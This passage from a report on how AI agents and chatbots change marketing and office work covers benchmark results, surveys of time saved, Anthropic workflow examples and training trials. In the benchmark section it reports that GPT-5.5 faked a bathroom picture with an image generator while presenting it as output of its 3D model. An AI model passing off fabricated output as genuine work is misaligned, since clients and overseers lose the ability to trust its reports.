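A day is also too short to learn what working mainly with AI is like. At Procter & Gamble, employees who worked alone with AI felt more enthusiastic afterward than pairs who worked with each other. Some of that enthusiasm may have come from the tool's novelty, and the researchers warn against assuming it would last.

### Tests of newer agents

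The AI in these experiments is more than two years old, and today's models are far better at writing, making images and carrying out long tasks. Field experiments take so long to publish that the models they test are usually obsolete by the time the results appear. Alibaba tested an AI agent with 647 customer service workers in August 2024, but the paper about it, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, didn't come out until May 2026.

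Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models) appear much faster, but they usually test an agent working alone. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including graphic design, video, data analysis and architecture. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects that took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000 in total, or about 25 hours and $580 each. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

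The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

One project was to make a one-minute animated ad for a tree-care company, to go with a recorded voice-over. Newer models produced smoother animation that matched the voice better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't accept even Fable 5's version as finished work.

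The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every attempt reached the limit and the client threw away the failures, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Most attempts probably cost less. A designer could also repair many of the failures in a few hours, which the score does not reflect. The index therefore probably underestimates what one skilled person can do with AI, though it is a fair test of whether a company could do without that person.

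Someone also has to recognise when the AI's work is bad. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human judges, and it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges approved 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge could only notice this by opening the model. A marketer who looks only at the finished picture could miss the same kind of problem.

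The projects in the index come with a clear brief and all the files, but a marketing department's work rarely does. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* points out that the index also leaves out project management and customer service, so it doesn't test the coordination that takes up much of a department's time.

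Two newer benchmarks cover marketing more directly. One, *AD-Bench* (2026), uses requests that advertisers made on a real platform. Most ask for simple descriptions of results, with a long tail of unusual questions. According to the paper, a test of only the common requests would make agents look better than they are. A company that cuts its analysts after seeing an agent handle routine reports would be overestimating the agent in the same way.

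*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must find the campaign with the highest click rate and relaunch it to the most engaged customers. Its marketing tasks check whether the agent did what the user wanted, but not whether it also did something it shouldn't have. A company would want to know both before letting an agent email its customers without approval.

### What each position can claim

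AI sometimes replaces a colleague's contribution, even with models from 2024, which gives some support to the view that a few employees can run a function. At Procter & Gamble, one person with AI matched a pair, partly because the AI covered a specialism that the company used to get from someone else. The saving may be larger in a real company, because the workshop spared the pairs from having to arrange meetings. Better models should also increase it. But having one person do the work of two on a single document is far from having one do the work of ten across a department, and only company cases such as Anthropic's come close to the larger claim.

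People who favor keeping the staff can point to the best proposals, which mattered most to Procter & Gamble because a single successful product can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A pair with AI had a 15% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 7.7% for one person with AI, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If their results were unrelated, two people working separately with AI would have had about the same chance as the pair of producing at least one such proposal, so the advantage came from having two people, whether or not they worked together.

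The researchers put the cost of a workshop for about 800 people at more than a million dollars, or roughly $1,250 per person. For that much, a company could double its chance of an outstanding idea. Most companies would pay that when choosing a new product, but few would for a better weekly sales report. The case for keeping people is therefore strongest where one excellent result is worth far more than several good ones.

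Both experiments had a comparison group and found that one person with AI could do a substantial part of what two people did, which weakens the sceptics' case. Sceptics can still point out that the extra output did not improve the ads' results on X, and that neither experiment followed anyone's job afterwards.

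## Where the freed time goes

In Procter & Gamble's workshop and the online ad experiment, people had at most a day to do one task that suited AI. A working week also includes meetings, phone calls and small jobs that people don't think to give to a chatbot, so AI saves a much smaller share of the week than of a well-chosen task. A company that wants to cut posts or move people to new work can use only the time saved across the whole week.

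### How much time AI saves in a week

Americans saved 2.2% of all their working hours by using generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming collect the figures in a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 53 minutes.

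That average covers everyone with a job, and only 39.2% of them had used AI for work in the previous week. If the whole saving belongs to those users, they saved an average of about 5.6% of their hours, or two and a quarter hours a week. The same calculation for 2024, when 28.2% used AI, gives 5.7%. The national saving therefore grew because more people used AI, while the average user saved no more than before, even though the models had improved greatly. People who started later may have jobs where AI helps less, which would hide any gains among the early users.

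The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports on a separate survey from March 2026, which asked people who had used AI at work that week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Of these, 10% said none, 25% said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four and 15% said more than four. Another 3% said AI had made their work take longer. The average is about two hours if we use the middle of each range and assume six hours for the top group, which is close to the estimate from the quarterly series.

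Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. AI had cut working time by 3.8% among those who had used it in the previous week, and by 1.4% across all workers. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a few cut their working time by more than 20%.

Marketers save more time with chatbots than most workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, in 11 occupations where chatbots can do a lot. Chatbot users saved an average of 3% of their hours, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. The savings depended heavily on how often people used the tools. For someone who works eight-hour days, saving 90 minutes frees 19% of their time if it happens every day, but less than 4% if it happens once a week.

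Two surveys published in 2026 give far higher figures. In BCG's *AI at Work*, 42% of office workers who use AI regularly and don't manage anyone said it saved them at least eight hours a week, as did 60% of those in marketing. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* reports an average saving of about 11 hours a week among 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer.

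| Source | Whom the figure covers | Saving in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| FRED Blog | All employed American adults | 0.9 hours |
| Suh and Oh | Koreans who used AI in the past week | 1.5 hours |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Americans who used AI in the past week | About 2 hours |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish marketers who use chatbots | 2.4 hours |
| BCG | Frontline marketing staff who use AI regularly | At least 8 hours for 60% of them |
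| Glean | People who work mostly on computers | About 11 hours |

Part of the gap comes from who answered. BCG counted only people who use AI at least several times a week, at organisations with revenue of $100 million or more, and its data are more recent than the Danish and Korean figures. The Census Bureau found that only 15% of recent users had saved more than four hours, so eight or 11 hours can't be typical of everyone who uses AI at work. BCG sells advice on AI and Glean sells AI software, so both benefit if the savings look large. All six figures depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

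### More work or longer breaks

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked what people would do with the time AI saved on a task, allowing more than one answer. Among users who had saved time, 85% said they would spend more time on other tasks and 29% said they would do more of the same task. Only 7% chose more breaks and 6% more leisure. Marketers answered much like everyone else.

Suh and Oh came to nearly the opposite conclusion in South Korea, where they think workers took most of the time saved as leisure on the job. They asked people how many hours they spent at work and how many of those they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Respondents then picked their main tasks and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours each took. They also estimated their output on each task, with their output before using AI set at 100.

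People who saved more time didn't produce more. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of the working day that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh suggest that many employees have a fixed amount to deliver. A salaried analyst who finishes the monthly report early earns nothing extra by starting another one, and may prefer to take a longer break.

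The Korean evidence that saved time became leisure is weaker than the paper's conclusion. If all of a 3.8% saving had become leisure, leisure's share of the day should have risen by around three percentage points. The actual rise was smaller, so much of the time probably went elsewhere. A near-zero correlation between time saved and output also doesn't mean that average output stayed flat, because output could have risen equally for people who saved a lot of time and people who saved little. When people guess at both numbers, their errors tend to hide any real connection between them.

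The Danish and Korean answers differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Danes said what they expected to do if AI saved them time. The national statistics office had invited them to take part, and few people like to tell an official body that they would take more breaks. The Koreans didn't have to say that they took more leisure, because the researchers calculated it from the hours they reported.

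The Danish figure is also a share of workers, while the Korean one measures time. A Danish worker who spends ten minutes of a saved hour on another task and the other 50 not working is still included in the 85%. The Korean sample represents the whole workforce, but the Danish one covers 11 mostly office-based occupations.

Spending more time on other tasks may not increase output, either. A marketer with a free hour might spend it polishing slides that were already good enough. That would count as more work in the Danish data but as no more output in the South Korean data. Humlum raised this problem in a remark to *Fortune*, quoted by Tangermann in *You'll Spit Take When You Hear How Little Time Workers Are Saving*: "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?"

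Both surveys are consistent with people staying at their desks, doing some other work and slowing down a little. An employer could get more out of the freed hours, but only by deciding what people should do with them.

### Pay and hours in the Danish records

Denmark keeps monthly records of every employee's pay and hours, so Humlum and Vestergaard could track both for chatbot users without relying on what users reported. They compared users with similar people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

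In the two years after ChatGPT's release, pay and recorded hours changed by almost the same amount for chatbot users and non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved over an hour a day. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their pay. Users did earn more than non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

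Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also didn't cut or add hours compared with other workplaces, to within 2%. Jobs for people in their early twenties had declined in several of the 11 occupations, including marketing, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

These records show that chatbot users did not simply use the freed time to go home earlier. If they had, their recorded hours would have dropped by about 3%, enough for the researchers to notice. The records can't distinguish extra work from leisure on the job, such as a longer coffee break, because the employer reports the same hours either way.

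Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work. Pay for those who had moved grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them learn the new job, or people in a new job may have had more reason to use chatbots. Either way, the moves had little to do with employers' AI programmes, whereas Vercel decided where its sales staff would go.

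The study is better evidence about chatbots than about small AI-equipped teams. Its records end in December 2024, when companies had given many employees a chatbot but few companies had rebuilt a department around agents. It also compares chatbot users with non-users, so it could miss an effect on both groups. The researchers looked for such an effect in several ways, including comparing the 11 occupations with the rest of the economy, and found no sign of one.

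### Why time on email fell and time in meetings didn't

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, used software logs rather than surveys to measure how people spent their time at their computers. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms took part in an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's email, document and video-meeting software. Half of the 7,137 workers, chosen at random, got a licence, and the study then tracked both groups for six months.

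Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without. Many of them barely used Copilot, and the median worker used it in only 39% of weeks. If the whole difference came from people who used it in at least half of the weeks, they each saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the 11.7 hours the average worker used to spend on email. This estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. Regular users also appeared to finish documents 5% to 25% faster.

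Time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot more in video meetings than anywhere else. Copilot can transcribe and summarize a meeting, so in principle somebody could skip the meeting and read the summary.

An employee can decide alone to answer emails faster, but shortening a meeting requires several people to agree. Suppose ten people meet for an hour every week, using ten hours of staff time. If one of them skips the meeting and reads a summary in ten minutes, that person saves 50 minutes. The other nine still meet, and they may assign the absent colleague work. Cancelling the meeting would save nearly all ten hours, but someone has to propose it, the others have to agree, and they need another way to settle what they used to settle there.

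Few teams in the experiment could have tried this. Firms could buy only 300 licences each, and the median participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. But people with more close colleagues using Copilot changed their habits in much the same way as everyone else. Dillon and colleagues conclude that bigger changes take time and effort from the whole organisation.

This result weakens the case that a department will shrink once each member has an AI assistant. The argument for very small teams depends heavily on eliminating handovers and meetings, and the assistant did not change that part of the week. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which had an interest in reporting shorter meetings, so the result is more believable.

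The experiment provides less evidence of how people used the time they saved on email. Regular users gained about four hours of uninterrupted time a week because they dealt with their messages in fewer, longer sessions. They didn't write significantly more documents, and the researchers found no sign that they had taken on new responsibilities. Some of the time may have gone to phone calls, conversations or work in other programs, which the software couldn't record.

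### Hours that nobody has planned for

Most employers let employees decide how to use the time AI saves them. BCG found that 66% of frontline employees who use AI regularly get little or no guidance on what to do with that time, and 58% don't put it into more strategic work, compared with 36% of senior leaders. In its announcement of the survey, BCG warns that saved time "leaks out of the organization" unless the company changes how it works.

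The word "strategic" fits a leader's job better than a copywriter's. A copywriter who spends three freed hours writing better ads has done useful work, but might truthfully say to BCG that none of it was strategic. The lack of guidance is more worrying, because a company that doesn't know where the free hours are can't move people to new work or eliminate a post.

Some employees don't tell their company how much time AI saves them. In Glean's survey, among people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 38% play down AI's help when they talk to their manager and 36% hide how much it helps them. They have good reason to be careful, because an employee who reports eight free hours a week may get eight hours of extra work, or may give the company an argument for cutting the job.

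### Checking, correcting and starting again

Workers spend some of the freed time checking, correcting and rerunning what AI systems produce. Glean's respondents spend an average of 6.4 hours a week on what the company calls "botsitting", which includes this work as well as giving the AI background information and switching between tools. Botsitting takes up 37% of the time they spend with AI, slightly more than the 36% in which they use it to get work done.

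Glean's announcement leaves open whether people had already subtracted these hours when they said that AI saved them 11. The saving is 11 hours if they had, but only 4.6 if they hadn't. Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management who co-wrote the study, says in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that he suspects most people don't realise how long they spend on the tools to get the savings they report. The true saving is therefore probably closer to 4.6 hours.

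Glean blames much of the extra work on AI that lacks access to a company's own information. It sells software that provides this access, so it has an interest in making the problem look big. But other surveys also find a good deal of review work. In BCG's survey, 52% of respondents said AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output, while 25% disagreed. In Denmark, checking quality and making sure AI use follows the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described.

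People who skip the checking often pass it on to someone else. In Glean's survey, 41% admitted they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain if asked. The Miami Herald describes a junior software engineer who submitted thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. The code had a fault, which a senior engineer already behind on a deadline had to find. In a survey, the junior engineer would have reported saving a lot of time, but the company may have lost time overall, and the senior engineer's hours cost more.

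How much checking a piece of work needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A marketer can skim 50 headlines in a few minutes and throw out the bad ones. A wrong figure in a report to the board looks just like a right one, so somebody has to trace each figure back to its source. Workers told Glean that more than a third of their sessions with AI fail and need a restart or substantial rework. Better models will lower that share, but people will still have to check the sessions that appear to have gone well.

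### A weekly report at Anthropic

According to Anthropic (2026), Ian Chan, who works in marketing operations at the company, used to spend one to two days a week compiling a report on its marketing performance. He had to find the figures in several systems, and some existed only in a message or a call transcript. The report now takes him up to two hours, which frees six to 14 hours a week on this one task, or 15% to 35% of a full-time job.

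Every Sunday evening, Claude automatically reads the previous report and the latest meeting transcript, looks up what the sales team is working on and collects the numbers from the company's database. On Monday Chan reviews the result, decides which points matter and has Claude write them up. Claude then follows another set of instructions to check every number in the draft against a verified source.

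Anthropic doesn't report that it needed fewer people as a result. Chan now spends much of his time helping other marketers, who can ask Claude for figures themselves but don't always know how to phrase the question or read the answer. He also makes sure Claude defines terms and sales regions the same way the database does. After a sales reorganisation, for example, marketing's numbers no longer matched the sales team's, and Claude asked him how to handle the difference.

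Part of the freed time goes to extra review work that AI created. Colleagues all over the company now produce figures that only Chan could produce before, so he has to think about their mistakes as well as his own. The company doesn't say how many hours this takes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the time saved is left.

His colleague Annabel Custer automated the setup of web pages and emails for events. One agent builds everything, a second tests it by signing up for the event, and she reviews the result before it goes live. Her main aim was to improve quality, because marketers who copied old pages sometimes sent confirmation emails with the wrong city. Quality gains like these are valuable, but they don't free up hours for a company to reassign.

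### From saved hours to posts

The table applies the survey figures to a hypothetical marketing team of ten people who each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total.

| Assumption | Hours saved per week | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% of all hours, the American average | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| 5.6%, the American average per user | 22 | 0.6 |
| 6.1%, Danish marketers who use chatbots | 24 | 0.6 |
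| 8 hours per person | 80 | 2 |
| 8 hours per person, minus review work | 33 | 0.8 |

The 2.2% figure averages in people who don't use AI, so it is too low for a team in which everyone does. The next two rows are a better guide, but even in those, the freed time adds up to less than one job.

If AI cuts each person's work on a ten-person team from 40 hours a week to 32, two people could in theory leave. The remaining eight would have 64 free hours between them, just enough to cover the 64 hours of work the two had been doing. They would have no spare time for a busy week or a colleague who falls ill.

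If people forget to subtract review work from the time they save, and it takes up the same share of the saving as in Glean's survey (6.4 hours out of 11), only 33 of the 80 hours remain. The team then has 367 hours of work a week, which is more than the 360 hours nine people can do, so it can't cut a position.

The 33 hours are also saved in small pieces. Each person's share is 200 minutes, which might come from spending four minutes less on each of 50 emails. Four minutes is long enough to answer another email but too short to take over part of a colleague's job. If half of the saved time is lost in gaps this short, the team has about 17 usable hours, less than half a full-time job.

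Even large time savings don't eliminate a job if the people with free time can't do its work. If everyone saves the full eight hours, as in the earlier example, and the team's only analyst resigns, 32 hours of work are left for the other nine people. They have 72 free hours between them, more than twice as many as they need. But if none of them can do the analysis, the company has to hire another analyst.

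Now suppose the coordinator resigns instead. The coordinator's 32 hours are spent booking meetings, chasing files and collecting approvals. Almost anyone can do this work, so four colleagues could take eight hours each. If the company also abolishes half the meetings and approvals, two colleagues are enough. The team saved the same number of hours in both cases, but it could regroup its tasks to leave one job empty only when the coordinator resigned.

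A company can therefore remove a post when the people with free time can do what is left of its work. This is easiest where everyone does the same work, as Vercel's ten sales representatives did. It may also be possible where many jobs share a time-consuming task. Suh and Oh found that a single task accounted for about 70% of the time the average user saved. If that task is the same for most of a team, such as writing weekly reports, the company can give what remains of the task to one person. The others then have several hours in a row free and can take on a substantial part of someone else's work.

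A growing company doesn't need any of this regrouping. At eight hours saved per person, the ten people can handle 25% more work in the same 400 hours while keeping their own jobs, with the analyst analysing more campaigns and the copywriter writing more ads. The company then avoids hiring two or three people without deciding whose job to break up, so the saving can affect its hiring plans long before anyone on the team loses a job.

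## The access and training workers need

Workers save these hours only if they can use the tools. A marketer or salesperson who doesn't program needs a licence for a capable AI tool, permission to connect it to company data, and help installing it. After that they need time to experiment, written instructions the tool can follow, and someone to ask when it fails. The fullest first-hand accounts come from Anthropic, where all of this was unusually easy to get, but some of it still went wrong.

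### From a licence to a working tool

AI tools are usually cheap. ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan for individuals, costs $20 a month in the United States (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *Mind the Gap*, 2026), and Vercel's sales agent cost no more than about $5,000 a year to run. Still, in a November 2025 survey by the New York Fed, 37% of American employees said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11% said their employer banned them (Liberty Street Economics, *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, 2026).

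Permission to use company data is harder to get, and without it the tool can do little. Jared Sires, a salesperson at Anthropic, had 600 or 700 customer accounts and had never written code before he joined. He used Claude Code to build a program that drafts replies to customers' emails, using a shared folder and the latest product documentation (Anthropic, 2026). A plug-in he later made for the whole sales team connects to seven systems, including customer records, Gmail and staff calendars. At most companies, someone in IT or legal would probably have to approve each connection.

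For sensitive data, Anthropic's data infrastructure team recommends MCP servers over letting Claude query the database directly. These connectors let a company limit and record what Claude reads. A company can also give an AI tool read-only access to a system. According to an Anthropic event page (2026), one of Austin Lau's workflows searches his Google Ads account for search terms he should exclude, gives its reasons, and waits for his approval.

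Lau might never have started without a colleague's help. When Claude Code came out, he had no idea what it was for, and he had to google how to open a terminal (the window where programmers type commands). Then a colleague posted an installation guide for non-technical employees on the company's Slack, and he followed it, according to Anthropic. The company's designers found the setup hard enough that they advise others to ask engineers for help. They also told Claude in a standing instruction that they were designers with little coding experience and needed detailed explanations and small changes.

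This part is getting easier. Sires's plug-in runs in Claude Cowork, a version of Claude for office work, and takes minutes to install.

People also need time to experiment. Lau built a simple calculator app to see what Claude would do before he built anything for his work. Sires rewrote the instructions for his email program hundreds of times because Claude's drafts were longer and more hedged than his own writing. He estimated that the program saved him two to three hours a day. If it took 50 hours to build, he would have recovered that time in about four weeks.

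But when he started, Sires had 10 to 15 customer calls a day and was answering emails until nine or ten at night. Few people that busy would find 50 spare hours. The employees with the most to gain from automation may be the least able to start, unless a manager temporarily reduces their other work.

### Writing down what people know

An AI tool can follow a company's way of working only if someone has written it down. At Anthropic, finance staff with no coding experience described their work in plain text files, saying which dashboard to open, which queries to run, and what spreadsheet to produce. Claude Code then carried out the steps, asking for details such as dates. People who know a job well can write such a file without programming, though they may never have put some of the steps into words.

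Anthropic calls reusable instructions of this kind "skills". Sires's plug-in contains more than 20, one of which takes about 90 seconds to gather what the company knows about a customer. Within months of its launch, roughly 80% of the sales staff were using the plug-in. Most of the others were new hires, even though Sires built the skills to help people settle in faster.

Sharing skills between teams has been more difficult. Lau said in his AirOps talk that this was still a gap at Anthropic, and that people who don't program were making do with GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If a leading AI company hasn't solved this, ordinary firms will probably have trouble too. A marketer might write an excellent guide to the brand's tone that the sales team never finds, or copies once and never updates.

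The sales team had an advantage because Sires gave up selling to build tools for it full time. One such person is 2% of a department of 50 but a quarter of a department of four, so a small team usually has to fit tool-building around its other work or borrow someone from another department.

Workers also need people they can ask, even when they have written instructions. Anthropic's data infrastructure team held sessions where colleagues showed each other how they used Claude Code and learned uses they might not have found alone. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams, some of whom got an AI system loaded with their firm's own knowledge. The system raised productivity, most of all for generalists, but colleagues also turned to specialists more than before. A firm that dismisses its specialists after writing down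 what they know may therefore lose people its other workers still rely on.

### Many workers use AI, but for few of their tasks

The quarterly survey behind the American time-saving figures also asks workers which tasks they use AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of workers used generative AI for their job in May 2026, and describes this use as "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80% of occupations, but no more than 70% of the workers who do any given task use AI for it.

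Marketing has one of the highest rates of AI use, with 78.7% of market research analysts and marketing specialists using it for some part of their job. But only 55% of people who develop marketing plans use it for that task. Two marketers with the same job title may work in very different ways, and a manager who plans staffing from the results of the one who uses AI more will overestimate what the department can do.

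The researchers also compared actual use with what they would expect from published estimates of how much AI could speed up each occupation's tasks.

| Occupation | Expected to use AI | Actually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
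| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |

Office support staff use AI far less than expected. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have weaker technical skills or less reason to use AI, and that rules on confidential data and fixed procedures limit their use of it. The survey also misses AI that people don't notice, such as a feature inside call-centre software. Still, these are the employees whose tasks a company is most likely to automate, and many of them would start any new job with little experience of AI.

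AI use at work also differs by pay and education. In the New York Fed's survey, 15.9% of workers earning under $50,000 had used AI at work in the past year, compared with 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. The figures were 58.7% for college graduates and 22.9% for everyone else.

The gap between men and women is smaller. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) puts it at 4.1 percentage points across 35 European countries and notes that it may have narrowed by late 2025.

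The work people do and their background explain only a small part of who uses AI. Among Americans, the task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13%. Accounting for differences between individual workers raises it to 44%, because some people use AI for most of what they do and others for almost nothing.

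### What employers encourage and forbid

The large individual differences could come from the employer as well as from workers' own talent for AI. *Mind the Gap* reports on surveys of workers in the United States and six European countries. Age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size together explained 16% to 19% of the variation in AI use within each country. Including whether the employer encouraged AI use raised this to between 42% and 47%.

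Among workers whose employer gave them neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. The United States had more AI users than the European countries, and encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap.

None of this proves that encouragement causes people to use AI. Managers probably encourage AI use most where AI is most useful, and people who already use it may be more likely to remember being encouraged. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) similarly found that in Denmark, encouragement, in-house tools and training were associated with higher use and smaller gaps between demographic groups.

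Giving workers a licence often achieves little on its own. In the Copilot experiment at 66 large firms, average use ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025).

Some employees use AI without their employer's help, since the basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are free. About 44% of American employees in the seven-country survey got no encouragement, tools or training. If 10% of them used AI anyway, the rate for such employees across all seven countries, they made up about one in ten American employees who used AI.

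The true share using unapproved tools could be lower, because an employer that offers no support may not object to AI, or higher, because people who break a ban have reason to hide it in a survey. Some of the 47% who use AI with encouragement but no tools may be putting company data into personal accounts, because their employers haven't supplied work accounts.

Bans also affect how to interpret low AI use. In the New York Fed's survey, 52% of employees either worked somewhere that offered AI tools or at least didn't report a ban or a lack of tools, and 39% of all employees had used AI in the past year. If every user came from that 52%, three-quarters of the people with access had used it. The real figure must be lower, because some people bring their own tools, but the estimate still suggests that lack of access keeps many people from using AI.

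### Trials of AI training

Employers offer far less training than workers want. Liberty Street Economics reports that 38% of American employees consider AI training important, while 15.9% work for an employer that offers it. Among recent AI users, 19% said their tasks took longer because they were still learning. But 61% of workers without access to training said they would not give up any pay to get it.

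*Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 164 law students took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, a second could use a chatbot, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training. Access alone didn't improve grades, but training raised the share who used the chatbot from 26% to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the group with access alone, about a third of a letter grade.

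Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the chatbot, though their estimates are imprecise. Greater use can hardly explain the whole gain, because the extra 15% of students who used it would each have had to improve by 1.8 grade points, or about two letter grades. Either the training also helped students who would have used the chatbot anyway, or the small trial, with about 55 students per group, overestimated the effect.

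Farach and colleagues compared two kinds of training for individuals in a trial at Gap, the clothing retailer, on the same day that workers there struggled with the set procedure for writing a plan in pairs. One covered Copilot's menus and abilities, along with basic prompts. The other taught people to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" instead of a search engine, compared it to a smart intern, and had them practise improving its answers over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, covering privacy, job losses and energy use.

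The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then looked at perfect scores, which went to 77% of the first group's documents and 62% of the second's.

But 55% of the "thought partner" group and 37% of the other group handed in nothing. Among everyone assigned to each kind of training, 35% of the "thought partner" group and 39% of the other group produced a perfect document, so the apparent advantage disappears. The two groups also worked at different times of day, and the "thought partner" group had just come from the frustrating pair exercise. Because everyone got some training, the trial can't show whether training is better than none.

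Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a plan for a much larger trial that should give a clearer answer. It would randomly assign about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks to four groups: short training sessions, emails with incentives and examples of useful applications, both, or neither. The programme was to run for four weeks from 18 May 2026 and focus particularly on employees who had access to AI but hadn't made it part of their work.

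The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. This is easy to measure, but an employee who learns to get a good answer in two messages instead of ten will seem to have become worse at using the tools. Three of the researchers work for OpenAI, which benefits when customers use its tools more.

Training in the tool may also leave out the harder task of finding where it fits into the work. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a blog post, summarises a randomised trial of 515 start-ups in a three-month programme. Both groups had the same AI models and training, but one outperformed the other, and the post concludes that gains on single tasks fade unless a firm adapts the work around them. BCG similarly associates a clear strategy with a 25-point increase in the share of people who see a measurable effect on the business, compared with about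 five points for better tools alone. BCG sells strategy advice, so its comparison deserves less weight than the trial.

The trials and surveys seem to give conflicting results on training. In the seven-country survey, workers with AI training were no more likely to use AI once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. But that survey measured whether people used AI, not how well, and employers that train their staff usually encourage them too. The law students' ten minutes of training may have worked partly as encouragement, by reassuring cautious students that it was all right to use the chatbot.

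### Whether most employees can learn it

A company can move existing staff to new work cheaply if most people can learn to work with AI quickly. But if working with AI takes a rare aptitude, the company has a reason to keep the few employees who have it and let the rest go.

Learning seems to carry over from one task to another. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs, out of an average of 4.7 tasks. Early users may just be keener on AI, so the researchers also looked at people whose other tasks were ones where AI is popular. They estimate that when the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI rises by ten percentage points, the worker becomes five to seven percentage points more likely to use it for a given task. This method assumes that, within a broad occupation, keen users don't end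 up in jobs with more of the tasks where AI is popular, which may not be quite true.

People with less education can also benefit quickly. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance and helped less-educated people most, although education still affected how well people used it. Employers therefore shouldn't assume that only graduates can do the new work.

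Building tools for other people is a different skill, and there is much less evidence on who can learn it. Lau and Sires both succeeded without a technical background, but they were unusually persistent. Lau says his curiosity can reach the point of "almost stubbornness", and most people would not revise a prompt hundreds of times. Anthropic also chose to write about them because they succeeded. The small number of builders doesn't prove that the ability is rare, though, because most of Anthropic's sales staff had no need to build an email program once Sires had shared his.

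No trial in this report has taught ordinary employees to build agents and followed them for a year. The available evidence suggests most office workers can learn to use a tool that someone else has set up, given permission and a little help. That favours redeployment, because a department can manage with one or two builders while everyone else contributes knowledge of customers and products. Running a function with one person is harder, because that person must be able to build the tools as well as do the job.

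## What the remaining jobs consist of

A marketer who also builds the tools spends less of the week producing material and more of it telling an AI system what to make, choosing between its drafts, correcting them and deciding what customers will see. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly describes the human share of such work as setting objectives, planning, selecting and combining outputs, and evaluating them critically.

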